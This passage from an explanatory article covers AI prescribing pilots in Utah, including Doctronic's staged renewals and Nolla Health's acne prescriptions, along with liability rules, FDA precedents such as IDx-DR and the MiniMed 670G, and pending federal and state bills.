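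A patient harmed by an AI renewal can still sue, because Utah suspended only its own enforcement powers. The company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Every prescription has a licensed doctor's name on it.

That doctor's responsibility is weaker than it sounds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This protection gives the doctor less reason to check the renewals issued under their name.

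Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

On 24 November the office and a state representative published a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the specific result, and can reject it, before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so phases 2 and 3 of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review under this definition. Systems without meaningful review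 could operate only in the sandbox, and anyone who controls one, including its developer, could face a malpractice claim for the full damages.

Liability also affects doctors who override AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. Doctors who fear a lawsuit may therefore follow the AI even when they have good reason to disagree, particularly if jurors never hear its error rate.

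### First prescriptions for acne

News reports contradicted each other about the acne pilot, which a company called Nolla Health runs. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), doctors must review every case, whereas TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes prescribing without direct human oversight. Utah's own FAQ resolves most of the conflict. A system ordinarily starts with clinicians checking its work in advance, has to reach a set rate of agreement with them, and only then moves to lighter monitoring. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages for Nolla:

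| Stage | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Daily, after the AI has issued the prescriptions |
| 3 | Later patients | Weekly, on a sample |

KLIF's account therefore fits the first 100 patients, and TechSpot's fits those who come after them.

The pilot covers adults with non-severe acne. The AI uses the patient's answers and photographs of their face to choose from approved creams and gels, and cannot prescribe pills. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

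Diagnosing acne gives the AI more responsibility than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already diagnosed the problem. But the wrong cream usually does less harm than the wrong heart drug, and patients can see whether their skin is improving. The first stage is still weak evidence because it is small. Even with no harmful prescriptions among 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

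Utah approved two more pilot programs at about the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. Neither had begun by 8 October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three programs could eventually operate without human review.

### Eye screening and insulin pumps

Years earlier, in April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes without a doctor having to interpret them. Its output is a recommendation to the primary care clinic either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

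Before the authorisation, the company tested IDx-DR on 900 people in ten primary care clinics and compared its results with those of an independent reading centre. The system detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. About a quarter of the patients had the disease, so roughly one positive result in four was a false alarm. A false alarm led to a visit to an eye specialist, and a missed patient would normally have another test a year later. The company also accepted liability for the system's errors.

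In September 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that adjusts the background dose every few minutes using a glucose sensor under the skin. It follows fixed equations, so it is not AI in the sense used here, and users still have to enter their meals. The FDA approved it even though a wrong insulin dose can kill within hours. The sensor soon shows the effect of each dose, and the pump limits how much it gives and returns to a preset dose if the readings become unreliable.

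The FDA also had evidence from 124 people who used the system for three months without a severe episode of low blood sugar. A later randomised trial of a similar system, Control-IQ, followed 168 people for six months. Control-IQ users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%.

Utah's pilots are also narrow in scope, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for these devices. Agreement with the company's own doctors is a weaker standard than agreement with an independent reading centre, and no sensor would detect a mistaken renewal within minutes. The state could learn more by randomly assigning willing patients to AI or ordinary renewals and comparing their blood pressure, hospital visits and missed doses.

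### Federal law and the doctors' association

AI prescribing involves both the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices (including some software), and the states, which decide who may practise medicine. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state sandbox cannot waive federal law. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene over Doctronic. This let the pilot continue but was not a finding that the system is safe.

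The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law. The system would need both the state's authorisation to prescribe and the FDA's approval, clearance or authorisation, so Utah's permission alone would not be enough.

Senator Bill Cassidy's draft bill of October 2026 would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical task by itself. ALEC, an organisation of state legislators, has drafted a bill for states that would go further. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* would make AI a recognised type of healthcare provider.

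The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, called in its 2023 principles for set points at which a person intervenes in a decision, with a doctor's judgement coming earlier when the possible harm is greater. In its 2019 policy, it said developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. Utah's insurance rule and its proposed limits on blood thinners are consistent with these positions. Phase 3 is harder to reconcile with them, because a doctor would see most renewals only at the request of the AI, the patient or a pharmacist.

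### What is allowed, proposed and forecast

| Status | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Since September 2016 | Insulin pumps that adjust the background dose automatically |
| Allowed | Since April 2018 | AI screening for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images |
| Pilot in Utah | Since January 2026 | AI renewals of about 190 drugs, with doctors' review reduced in stages |
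| Pilot in Utah | Announced October 2026, ends 5 October 2027 | First prescriptions of acne creams and gels, also with staged review |
| Proposed in Congress | January 2025 | AI as a prescriber, if both the state and the FDA authorise it |
| Proposed in the Senate | October 2026 | A Medicare test of paying for AI that performs clinical tasks by itself |
| Proposed in Utah | 24 November 2026, for the 2027 session | A definition of meaningful review, and malpractice liability for those who control autonomous systems |
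| Forecast by Doctronic | "Soon", as of July 2026 | Fully automated renewals |
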